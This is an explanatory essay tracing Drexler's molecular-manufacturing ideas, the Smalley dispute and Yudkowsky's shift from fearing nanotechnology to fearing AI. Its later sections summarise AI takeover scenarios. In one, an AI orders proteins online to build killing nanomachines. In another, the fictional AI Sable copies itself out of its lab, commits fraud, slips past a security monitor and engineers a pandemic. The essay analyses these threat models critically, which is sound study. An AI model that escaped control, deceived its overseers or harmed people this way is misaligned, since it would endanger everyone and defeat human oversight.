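# Drexlerian nanotechnology in Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking about AI risk

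## What did Drexler propose, and what did Yudkowsky take from him?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things with molecular machines that place reactive molecules exactly where they should bond. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his MIT doctoral thesis. He first called the subject nanotechnology, but changed the name after researchers began using that word for many other kinds of small-scale work. Nobody has yet built the kind of machine he described.

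Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI and a co-founder of the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He is best known for arguing that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, would probably kill everyone. Drexler's machines are his standard example of how it could do so.

### Placing molecules one at a time

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid and letting them collide, which gives little control over where a small molecule will attach to a large one. Drexler's example is a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. Stirring will seldom replace just one of them and leave the other ninety-nine alone. An assembler, his name for a molecular machine that builds by positioning reactive molecules, would carry the small molecule to the chosen spot and keep it away from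 the other spots.

This kind of chemistry, in which mechanical positioning rather than random collision decides which atoms bond, is called mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the machine can also apply physical force to supply the energy for a reaction that would not otherwise happen.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduced Drexler's picture of a single step, in which a tool adds carbon to a growing object. The tool holds a carbene, a fragment whose end carbon has too few bonds and reacts readily. The machine brings that carbon to a strained double bond on the object, where it bonds. The carbon is now bonded to both the object and the tool, so the machine has to free the tool. A quarter turn breaks half of the double bond between tool and carbon, and a straight pull breaks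 the rest. The carbon stays on the object, the tool takes on a new fragment, and the machine repeats the step at the next place.

Drexler assumed that one arm could do about a million such operations a second. An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could swing about fifty million times as often. For an arm that size, a million strokes a second would be like a person moving an arm once a minute. Some enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

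Even at that speed, building anything large layer by layer would take a long time. Suppose arms cover a flat sheet, each building on a patch 100 atoms by 100. One layer of the patch holds 10,000 atoms, so an arm that places a million atoms a second finishes 100 layers a second. At that rate, the sheet would take about an hour to become as thick as paper and more than a year to become a meter thick. Much faster arms might overheat.

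Drexler's solution was to build in stages. Small machines make many small blocks at once, larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he estimated that if each part consists of a thousand smaller parts, ten levels of assembly separate a car from its molecules. The worked example in *Nanosystems* is a nanofactory, an enclosed system of many molecular machines that makes about a kilogram of product in about an hour.

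### Thirty-six doublings

A machine that can build almost anything can build a copy of itself, and Drexler estimated how long that would take. He allowed a million atoms for an arm and a hundred million for the small computer that runs the machine. With the other parts, the total came to less than 150 million atoms, which he raised to a billion to leave a margin. One arm placing a million atoms a second would take 1,000 seconds, so the machine would copy itself in about seventeen minutes, roughly as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

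Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. If only the first machine worked, it would have made 36 copies by the end. But every copy makes copies too, so the number doubles each round:

2 × 2 × 2 × … (36 times) = 2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines. If each is made of a billion carbon atoms, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, and all of them together weigh little more than a milligram. About thirty more doublings bring the total to a ton, still within the first day. By Drexler's figures, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

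They would do so only if the chemicals lasted, and Drexler adds that the bottle would run dry long before. In the gray goo scenario, the replicators consume the living world instead. Drexler describes tough, omnivorous machines that run on fuel or sunlight and build copies of themselves from common materials. They spread like pollen, out-compete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days. People who followed the subject chose the name to make the point that something can win an evolutionary contest and still be worth less than a weed, not to describe the machines' color or texture.

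The calculation covers only the time needed to place atoms. It leaves out the time a machine would need to find raw material, break it down and get rid of heat, which might not matter much in a bottle of prepared chemicals but could matter a great deal in a forest. Drexler later dropped the free-living replicator from his plans. In letters that Baum published in 2003, he described nanofactories with no roaming nanobots. These could still make more nanofactories, so their number could still double, but a factory that depends on conveyors and prepared feedstock would not consume a forest.

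### From proteins to stiffer machines

All of this depends on tools that nobody had in 1986. Drexler's proposed route starts with proteins, because cells already run on protein machines. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order set by a strand of RNA, so it is a programmable machine for building molecules. Genetic engineers could already get bacteria to produce any chain of amino acids they specified, but they could not work out which chain would fold into the shape they wanted.

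Drexler thought this was less of an obstacle than it looked. Biochemists were trying to predict how natural proteins fold, and those proteins had not evolved to be easy to predict. An engineer could choose only chains that fold predictably.

Designed proteins would then serve as the first tools. One might add carbon atoms layer by layer to form a diamond fiber. Later protein tools, under programmed control, would build small solid objects of metal, ceramic or diamond, including the parts for a second generation of assemblers. Protein would be replaced because it stops working when it dries out, freezes or gets too hot. Drexler's followers would prefer a material they call diamondoid. Chemists use that word for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but in this literature it means any strong, stiff material built like diamond.

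In *Nanosystems* Drexler plans the route backward, from a diamondoid factory to a simpler system that could build it, then to a still simpler one. He ends with methods a laboratory might attempt, in which blocks either assemble through random motion in a liquid or, if small, are positioned by a fine mechanical tip. In 1986 he had expected the whole development to spread across the world within ten to fifty years, which means by 2036 at the latest.

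Drexler answered the obvious doubts mostly by pointing to cells. Heat makes molecules shake, but the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes fewer than one error in a hundred billion operations at ordinary temperatures, because it proofreads. Radiation damages cells too, but they repair themselves. He argued that evolution never produced an assembler because it proceeds by small changes, and an organism cannot shut down its protein-making system while it changes over to another. These are good answers, but they show only that molecular machines can work when they are wet, warm and made of protein. He had to rely on calculation to argue that dry, stiff ones would work better.

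### Arguing from physics

Drexler calls this sort of calculation exploratory engineering. He explained it with the example of rockets, in a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009). Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking and engineering skills to build a large rocket, but the physics of propulsion was understood well enough to work out some of what one would do.

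The method depends on margins. A bridge designer doesn't need to know the exact load on a cable or the exact load that would snap it, as long as the first is smaller than the second. Someone designing a molecular machine can likewise assume more atoms and slower arms than seem necessary. If the design still works, a real machine should do at least as well. This gives a lower bound on what is possible but doesn't predict when it will be built, and Drexler conceded that engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will arrive. He did expect people to design molecular machines on computers well before they could make any, so years of designs might become hardware very suddenly once the first assembler existed.

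Drexler also compared molecular machines to Leonardo da Vinci's designs. Leonardo's ball bearings and gears were sound, but centuries passed before anyone could make parts hard and precise enough to build them. His flying machines could never have flown, because he had no science of aerodynamics to calculate with. Drexler put molecular machines in the same category as the bearings, arguing that science already understands how atoms bond. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, thought that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, but some chemists were much more skeptical.

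### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules. He had taken up nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers could not exist. In a chemical reaction, each atom's position affects the others nearby, so to control the reaction fully, a machine would need a finger on each of them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and so many fingers would not fit in a space a nanometer across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often stick to the finger carrying it instead of coming off in the right place.

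Drexler and several colleagues answered the same year, and he returned to the argument in the 2003 letters. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would hold a whole reactive molecule, without having to hold each atom separately, because the atoms stay bonded to their neighbors. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without extra fingers, and ribosomes build complicated molecules in every living cell. If fat and sticky fingers were a fundamental barrier, ribosomes could not work either.

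This reply looks decisive against the 2001 article, and Smalley more or less granted it. He agreed in Baum that something like an enzyme can do precise chemistry. But he objected that enzymes work in water and cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that no organism makes steel, titanium or a crystal of silicon. (Experiments had shown some enzymes working in other solvents.) He argued that Drexler's machines would be limited to roughly the materials of biology if they worked in water, and would otherwise need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

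Drexler answered that a nanofactory would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring the reactants together and keep everything else away. For suitable reactants, he said, theory predicted about a million operations a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different target. Smalley replied to this last point in his final letter, writing that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

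The exchange stopped there, and Smalley died in 2005. The letters are bad-tempered (in the last one Smalley accuses Drexler and the people around him of scaring children), but the two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both accepted that positioning a molecule can make it react. Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler had cautioned in 1986 that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. The two still disagreed about how much assemblers could build, and in particular whether they could build their own parts. Only experiments on particular reactions could answer that, and in 2003 there were few to cite. *Nanosystems* could not settle the question, because Drexler's design for a manipulator arm has about four million atoms and he does not specify where each one goes.

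The physicist Richard Jones raised a separate concern from the one about fingers. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he worried about the strong surface forces and constant random motion that small machines would meet outside a cold vacuum. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, looked briefly into the subject and found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive, if ever.

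### What Yudkowsky drew from the books

Yudkowsky read Drexler long before any of this. In a 2022 online comment, he suggested that someone write an introduction for people who had not grown up with *Engines of Creation* at twelve and *Nanosystems* at twenty, which implies that he had read them at those ages. Given his birth date, he would have read the first in about 1991 and the second in 1999 or 2000, close to his own 1999 forecasts about nanotechnology. When a member of a mailing list asked what a very bright ten-year-old should read, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Recommendations for Juvenile SF*, listed *Engines of Creation* alongside Susan Cooper, *Dune* and Richard Feynman's lectures on quantum electrodynamics.

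In the 2022 comment, Yudkowsky answered a reader who had asked how confident he was that such machines are physically possible, and why. His reply was a short version of Drexler's argument. Living things show that molecular machines work. Physics and advance design work show that much better ones could exist, held together throughout by strong covalent bonds instead of the weak forces that keep a protein folded. He wrote that such machines would be to bacteria as airplanes are to birds. Drexler had used birds in the same way, arguing that they proved flight was possible and that jets then outflew them.

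Yudkowsky's summary was that "we basically know it's possible." That is true of molecular machines in general, since cells are full of them. For the covalent kind, he claimed more than the dispute with Smalley had established. The airplane half of the comparison rests on Drexler's calculations, and by asking about the list of reactions, Smalley was questioning whether those calculations describe anything a machine could make.

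*Engines of Creation*, which Yudkowsky read at twelve, also discusses AI. Drexler opens his chapter on destruction with two threats to life on Earth, replicating assemblers and thinking machines. He expected each to hasten the other, because automated engineering would speed the development of assemblers, and assemblers would build far smaller and faster computers.

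## Why did Yudkowsky first fear nanotechnology, and later AI?

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky feared one of Drexler's two threats, assemblers, and put his hopes in the other, thinking machines. He expected countries to turn molecular machines into weapons and destroy humanity with them. In 1999 he advised building a superintelligence as fast as possible, in time to prevent this, which is almost the opposite of the advice he is now known for. During the 2000s he came to see superintelligence itself as the greater danger.

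### Outrunning nanotechnology

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes how to bring about the Singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the creation of an intelligence greater than human. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and that the way to survive was to develop AI first. He proposed a seed AI, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself until it was more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

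Yudkowsky estimated that nanotechnology would arrive in 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in 2040. Each estimate assumed that progress continued at its current pace and that neither of the other technologies came first. AI would therefore arrive ten years too late to precede nanotechnology unless someone sped it up. He thought that was possible, because AI was easy to invest in, but he saw no hope of bringing uploading forward by thirty years.

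Yudkowsky's first idea was to give the core software away and let companies build an industry on it, as they had with Linux. After the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) started in July 2000, he planned for a private research team instead.

Yudkowsky mainly feared that nanotechnology would be used in war. In January 1999 he still listed gray goo among the most likely ways for humanity to die, but by November he had told a correspondent that any half-sane designer could avoid it. He had been reading about the world wars and had concluded that countries fighting a real war use every weapon they have.

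Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to strike back. Yudkowsky argued that deterrence would fail with nanotechnological weapons because a country could develop them with less warning to its rivals, a first strike would be more likely to succeed, and the attacker would gain more from it. A nuclear power that felt threatened might decide to attack first.

Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how events would unfold. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what people could do with it at each stage, or how long they would need to write the software. This gap is serious because the 2010 deadline makes sense only if usable weapons follow soon after the first assembler.

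He also planned for losing the race. He wanted some people to be living in space already when the weapons arrived, out of their reach and able to raise children. As long as intelligent life survived somewhere, he reasoned, someone would eventually build an AI.

But he thought the most effective preparation was to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and keep it ready for the computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The chess computer Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov by examining far more moves than he could. Enough computing power might likewise make up for a seed AI's lack of intelligence, in which case superintelligence would follow nanotechnology almost at once.

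### The forecasts and how they turned out

In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes a 1999 essay that shows why the danger seemed so close to Yudkowsky. He thought the tools were nearly ready and people lacked only the design. Laboratories could already make proteins to order and move single atoms with a fine probe, and researchers had spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms. Yudkowsky wrote that 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would lead to nanotechnology overnight.

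He made several forecasts with dates:

| Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 1999 | War with nanotechnology before 2015, and 2003 at the earliest | No such war |
| Yudkowsky, March 1999 | A seed AI surpasses humans in about 2020, and 2006 at the earliest | Not by 2020 |
| 1999 essay quoted by Garfinkel | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Did not arrive |
| Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity* | Nanotechnology in 2007–2015 (65% likely) or 2002–2020 (95%), with even odds by 2012, later moved to 2010 | Did not arrive |
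| 2001 forecast quoted by Garfinkel | His institute's AI surpasses humans in 2005–2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen |

The 30% figure is harder to judge. Humanity's survival is consistent with a 30% chance, but the weapons he expected to kill it never appeared. In 2015, the last year he had allowed for them, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* described a subject with a few small nonprofits working on it and little explicit attention from academics, although related fields such as DNA nanotechnology were active. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* later gave advanced nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without help from transformative AI.

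The website Boys Who Cried AI quotes Yudkowsky as giving a greater than 70% chance that molecular nanotechnology would arrive between 2003 and 2015. The site cites Garfinkel's post, but the essay quoted in that post gives 2010 as the latest date. The quotation is probably a garbled version of the March 1999 message, in which 2003 and 2015 are dates for a war and the chance of survival is 30%, which implies a 70% chance of not surviving.

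Yudkowsky has since disowned these views. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue, he quotes the March 1999 forecast and says that the teenager who made it was plainly wrong. He adds, partly as a joke, that almost nobody in 1999 was putting probability distributions on such things. But he did so himself in *The Plan to Singularity*, and nanotechnology did not arrive within either of his ranges.

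Garfinkel thinks this record should make people wary of deferring to Yudkowsky about AI. Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that nanotechnology would soon bring disaster, as he now is about AI. Garfinkel concedes that he deliberately picked bad predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. The record is a fair reason to distrust Yudkowsky's dates and percentages, but it doesn't show a mistake in his arguments about AI, which have to be judged on their own premises.

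### When AI became the danger

At least one person told Yudkowsky at the time that he had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order. In March 1999 a member of the same mailing list, who signed himself den Otter, called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people." He wrote that a superintelligence would be a god facing monkeys with fancy toys. Yudkowsky answered that a world with neither technology was practically impossible. He said he would rather take his chances with the superintelligence, because it might be benevolent, while goo could not decide to spare anyone.

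In November den Otter put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 99%. Yudkowsky suggested that someone so sure was more likely to be totally wrong than someone who claimed 70%. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky himself has recently held that misaligned AI is virtually 100% likely to kill everyone.

In the 1990s Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would work out what was right for itself, whatever ideas its makers gave it. He wrote in 1998 that only an unstable form of insanity could shield an AI from "the external truth." In March 1999 he wrote that with enough superintelligence he would arrive at the same truth wherever he started. If that was right, an AI's makers had little reason to spend years choosing its goals. People might still be in danger, since nobody knew what the AI would conclude was right.

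Yudkowsky's definition of failure also made nanotechnology seem worse than AI. *The Plan to Singularity* defines complete failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, permanently preventing a Singularity. He wrote that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. By that standard, a nanotechnological war that killed everyone was a complete failure, but a superintelligence that killed everyone was not, because the superintelligence would survive.

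He gave up his confidence in stages. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a proposal for giving an AI benevolent goals that it would keep as it rewrote itself. By then he clearly thought the makers' choices mattered. In autobiographical posts in 2008 he explained why he had abandoned his belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. A mind can be extremely good at achieving goals without having any reason to adopt human ones. Garfinkel points out that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes explains why he took so long to worry about AI, but does not address his failed forecast about nanotechnology.

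### What a lead in nanotechnology would give its owner

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In a post called *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky asked whether the first group to get nanotechnology could take over the world.

A company that writes better software still has to buy its chips and electricity, and it cannot improve those itself. A nanofactory could make its own parts, solar cells and more nanofactories. Its owner would need the outside economy much less, so a small lead might keep growing. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups in a race, with one of them a week ahead. Robert Freitas had calculated that some kinds of replicator could spread through the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might seem like more than enough to win.

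Yudkowsky then explained why replicators alone might not be enough. Someone with a great many of them would have no weapons and no means of governing. They would still have to design fusion weapons, or bacteria-sized surveillance machines, and get them to work.

Machines can also be partly self-replicating. A factory might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from materials in the environment, others would have machines that could copy themselves from prepared feedstock. Those countries would also still have their nuclear missiles, which he now thought would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology. In January 1999 he had written that deterrence would not work.

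He thought progress might be gradual mainly because molecular machines would be hard to design. He found *Nanosystems* properly cautious everywhere except on debugging, where Drexler assumes that a broken part fails immediately, visibly and without side effects. People already control every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. He expected the same difficulty with molecular machines, even after people could make them.

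Faster thinkers could remove that limit. If uploads ran on nanocomputers at ten thousand times human speed, they would do about a year's work in an hour, and a one-day lead could be decisive. But he didn't really expect this either. He expected someone to use the nanocomputers to brute-force an "unFriendly AI", "followed in short order by the end of the world." Nine years earlier, his best plan for saving the world had been to brute-force an AI on nanocomputers.

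In the discussion below the post, he called nanotechnology simpler and less worrisome than AI. He argued that AI projects depend more on insight, so one could pull further ahead of the others. Existing computers may be capable of more than anyone knows how to make them do, and a new idea could suddenly make that capacity usable. AIs built in different ways would also find it harder to share improvements. Even if several AIs kept pace with each other, they might reach a compromise that left humans out.

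Yudkowsky still worried about nanotechnology. He doubted that society could survive even a credible report that it was about to arrive. But by 2008 he thought that anyone who had the technology would still be short of design work, which a superintelligence could supply.

### Was the hurry justified?

In March 1999 Yudkowsky called the treatment people could expect from a superintelligence a fifty-fifty coinflip. He still thought this route offered about ten times as much chance of a happy outcome as all the others together. He wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he never did this kind of arithmetic, but his figures are enough for a rough version. If the total chance of survival was 30%, about 27 points came from AI and 3 from everything else:

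- AI comes first: 27% ÷ 0.5 = 54%
- AI does not come first: 100% − 54% = 46%
- Chance of survival if AI does not come first: 3% ÷ 46% ≈ 6.5%

By these numbers, rushing to build a superintelligence made sense if it had better than about a one-in-fifteen chance of treating people well. This low threshold helps explain why Yudkowsky could recommend building one as fast as possible, almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

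Yudkowsky had accepted a low standard of AI safety only because he thought people were almost certain to die if AI did not come before nanotechnology. Nanotechnology turned out to be much further away than he had expected. If people had, say, an 80% chance of surviving without a rushed AI, the rushed AI would need to give them at least an 80% chance too.

He also treated the odds of the coinflip as fixed. Working quickly would not change them if a superintelligence found the moral truth by itself. But if it is safe only if its makers have first solved a hard problem about its goals, each year they cut from the work may make it less likely to be safe. On his later view, the argument for hurrying would therefore have been weak even if nanotechnology had been as close as he feared.

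Yudkowsky kept another part of the argument he had made to den Otter in 1999, that humanity would have to face a greater intelligence sooner or later even if it got through nanotechnology. By 2008 he had a further reason to want a safe AI first, because he thought nanocomputers would let people build an AI that they understood less well. In a book chapter on AI and global risk that year, he argued that people can usually speed up a technology more easily than they can stop one, so they should ask which technology they want to arrive first.

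A reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked why, in that case, he didn't favor slowing AI down while people worked on making humans smarter. He replied that he had little control over how fast others worked and didn't trust human enhancement to arrive before AI. He could speed up the theory of Friendly AI, which he considered largely separate from the theory needed to build an unfriendly one. He was still in a hurry, but his goal was now to learn how to make AI safe before anyone else learned how to build it.

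When he came to fear AI, Yudkowsky kept much of his earlier picture of how quickly events would unfold. In August 1999 he had described a scenario he hoped for, involving some seed AI code, a worldwide computer network and a laboratory with a poorly secured internet connection at Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers. He wrote that it would all be over before anyone had time to panic.

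## What does nanotechnology do in his argument about AI takeover?

Yudkowsky's later scenarios resemble the one he hoped for in 1999. In both, an AI starts with an internet connection and soon has molecular machines. In the later ones, however, the AI doesn't need to find a company already trying to build assemblers, and everyone dies. He uses these scenarios to explain how a computer program could physically harm people and then manage without the people who keep its computers running.

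### The scenario from 2008 to 2023

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early version in his chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI works out how proteins fold, so that it can design new ones. It orders what it needs over the internet from commercial suppliers, and someone combines the deliveries without knowing what they are for. The AI now has a crude molecular machine, which it uses to build a better one, and so on until it reaches molecular nanotechnology. He guessed that this would take about a week.

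He admitted that this was only a plan he had thought of himself. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week, and might well find a better one.

By about 2013 Yudkowsky was using the story to argue that a superintelligence would not need money or trade with people to get what it wanted. He said that it would look for the fastest route to power in the physical world, and that selling things to humans is slow. It would go through several stages of nanotechnology, using each to build the next, until it could arrange atoms however it liked. He wrote that anything more advanced would be "just overkill" from a human point of view.

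The best-known version is in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Point 2 is that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure." The route is the same, but it now ends with "diamondoid bacteria." These would copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment.

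Yudkowsky recalled that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. They asked less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 is a fair answer to those critics, but it covers only the first step of the plan.

In an article for *Time* in March 2023, he again described an AI that starts out on the internet and achieves molecular manufacturing by ordering proteins. In a TED talk the next month, he did not specify a method, and said only that something smarter than people would find a quick and reliable way to kill them. He had already asked readers not to treat his examples as forecasts. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he objected to summaries that begin "Eliezer's main scenario for this is" and asked people to write that he had "sketched a hypothetical."

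### The lower-bound argument

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model." He means that a superintelligence could do at least this much, and that this much would be enough. The argument has five premises:

1. Physics allows molecular machines at least as good as the ones Drexler analyzed.
2. A superintelligence could design such machines and get the first ones built, even if it started with only an internet connection.
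3. The machines could supply it with power, computers and factories, so it would no longer need people.
4. They could also kill everyone before anyone had time to respond.
5. If a superintelligence found a better plan, it would use that one instead.

A superintelligence could therefore destroy humanity, either because it wanted to or because it had other goals and didn't care what happened to people.

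Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, defend the first premise in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are already microscopic solar-powered factories, and they can double in number in less than a day. Better machines should be possible because evolution, as Drexler had noted, works by small changes and so cannot easily fix an awkward design. For example, one nerve between a giraffe's brain and throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up, although in fish the same nerve took a direct route to the gills.

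Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, which would store oxygen under pressure in a tiny diamond or corundum tank. By his figures, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They accept that this exact design might fail, but argue that engineers need only one design that works, so a flaw in one proposal is weak evidence that the job is impossible.

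This supports the first premise well, but not the second. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a machine can be physically possible without an early superhuman AI being able to build it. Their best guess is that it could, because they think the problem mostly takes thought and would not need long testing. A calculation about materials can fairly be called a "lower bound" because the designer can leave a margin, but nobody has a similar calculation for how much an AI could work out before it had to run experiments.

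The fifth premise also depends on the second. If the nanotechnology plan works, it sets a lower bound on how dangerous the AI is, because a better plan can only make the AI more dangerous. Otherwise, Yudkowsky would have to show that some other plan is good enough.

### Why the AI has to do without people

An AI runs on chips in data centers. People generate the electricity, repair the machines and make replacement chips in factories that depend on suppliers all over the world. If an AI killed everyone with a disease, the power would soon fail and the AI would stop too. An AI trying to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them.

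Molecular machines would remove that reason. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they get energy from sunlight and materials from air, double in number every hour, and join together to build larger things such as power plants. The same technology both kills people and replaces them. In one interview, Yudkowsky described an AI that at first gets humans to do things for it, but once it has nanofactories, he said, "you don't need the humans anymore."

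One critic of *AGI Ruin* objected that this leaves out most of the work the AI would have to do. A single tiny machine has very little computing power, so the AI would still be running in human data centers while its machines spread. To become independent, it would have to replace everything from silicon mining to final assembly without anyone noticing. The critic thought the AI would do better to cooperate, since people willingly build more infrastructure for an AI that is useful to them.

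A commenter replied that a hostile AI would see this too, so it would cooperate for as long as it needed people and keep checking whether it still did. This is a good answer to the idea that dependence makes an AI safe. But the takeover would be slower than in the original scenario, because the AI would have to spend years building an industry in full view of the people it plans to replace.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it, gets money through fraud and freelance work, and promotes research on robots. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on treatments it designs, which lets it choose whom to save. It still needs workers to keep its computers running, and humanoid robots take over people's jobs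 as they die.

Sable builds molecular machines only in the last chapter of the story, three years after it left the laboratory. By then it has learned to redesign itself and has become a superintelligence, and people have lost control. Sable develops the machines in about a week. Once it has them, it no longer needs the remaining people. If nothing kills them sooner, they die when Sable's power plants boil the oceans or its solar collectors block the sunlight.

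In the book, nanotechnology comes after the AI has won. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement that their guess about such technology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book," and that they deliberately left it out of the takeover. They haven't abandoned the idea, since they still think a superintelligence would probably have an overwhelming technological advantage. But they present only the ending of Sable's story as a prediction. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

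The slower story has its own weakness, because it depends on luck that a superintelligence with molecular machines would not need. Sable has to get through years in which someone might catch it, and it is partly because a security monitor is distracted and some neighbors play the bagpipes that the outbreak succeeds.

### Burning the GPUs

Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology in an example of what people might ask an AI to do. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that building a powerful AI that does what its makers want would save nobody if a careless competitor could build a dangerous one six months later. The first group would need a "pivotal act," a single task big enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is using nanomachines to find and burn all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI.

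He says he doesn't recommend this. He means it as a slight overestimate of how much power the task would take, and uses it to show why a safe, weak AI would be no help. An AI that could build those machines could also build machines that kill everyone. Its makers also couldn't let it practice, because a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would cost too much. So whatever made the AI safe in training would have to keep working on a task the AI had never done.

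In 2022, a reader doubted that the analogy with bacteria extends to a machine that can recognize a computer chip and destroy nothing else. Bacteria are evidence that a machine can copy itself and consume whatever it meets, but they are much weaker evidence that it can be so selective. This is a bigger problem for the rescue plan than for the takeover scenario, because an AI that didn't care about people could use the less selective machine.

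Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, rejected the idea of a pivotal act in his reply to *AGI Ruin* that year. He thought well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise use to grow. He also pointed out that governments would rightly see a company with that much power as a threat to their existence. Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that such modest measures would not stop the competitor six months later. But he assumes that the competitor's AI could still take over a world where many others had been using AI to prepare.

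### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky seems to have invented this phrase. Its first known use is in his tweet from September 15, 2021, although he had written about diamondoid materials for years. The phrase caught on as a sign of how strange his views were. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used it as an example of a future technology that feels unreal but might still happen. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around AI risk, called it "patently ridiculous."

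In 2023 a computational physicist complained that the phrase sounds like an established scientific term, but that readers who looked it up would find only Yudkowsky and people quoting him, and might conclude that he had made the whole thing up. Researchers had studied building with diamondoid, but under another name.

Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond this way. The physicist thought the new term was worse, because covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry and ordinary bacteria are full of them.

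The physicist was right about the wording. Yudkowsky meant that strong bonds would replace the weak forces that keep a protein folded, and "covalently bonded" doesn't convey that. When another commenter suggested "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing," the physicist said this would be much better because it wasn't presented as a technical term. Clara Collier notes in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares write of "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond" in their 2025 book.

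Some of his readers had worried about the example long before he coined the phrase. In *For FAI*, an online discussion from 2013, one contributor warned that physicists would see people who talked this way as cranks with their own theories of physics. Another replied that nanotechnology was only one of about a dozen technologies an AI could use, so the chance that at least one would work was high.

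### Does the argument need the example?

Commenters on the physicist's article argued about this using the example of a ship. Alice says the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert tells her that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbank instead. She may be right, but the commenter who told the story thought people should trust her prediction a little less, especially if she had been talking about the boilers for years.

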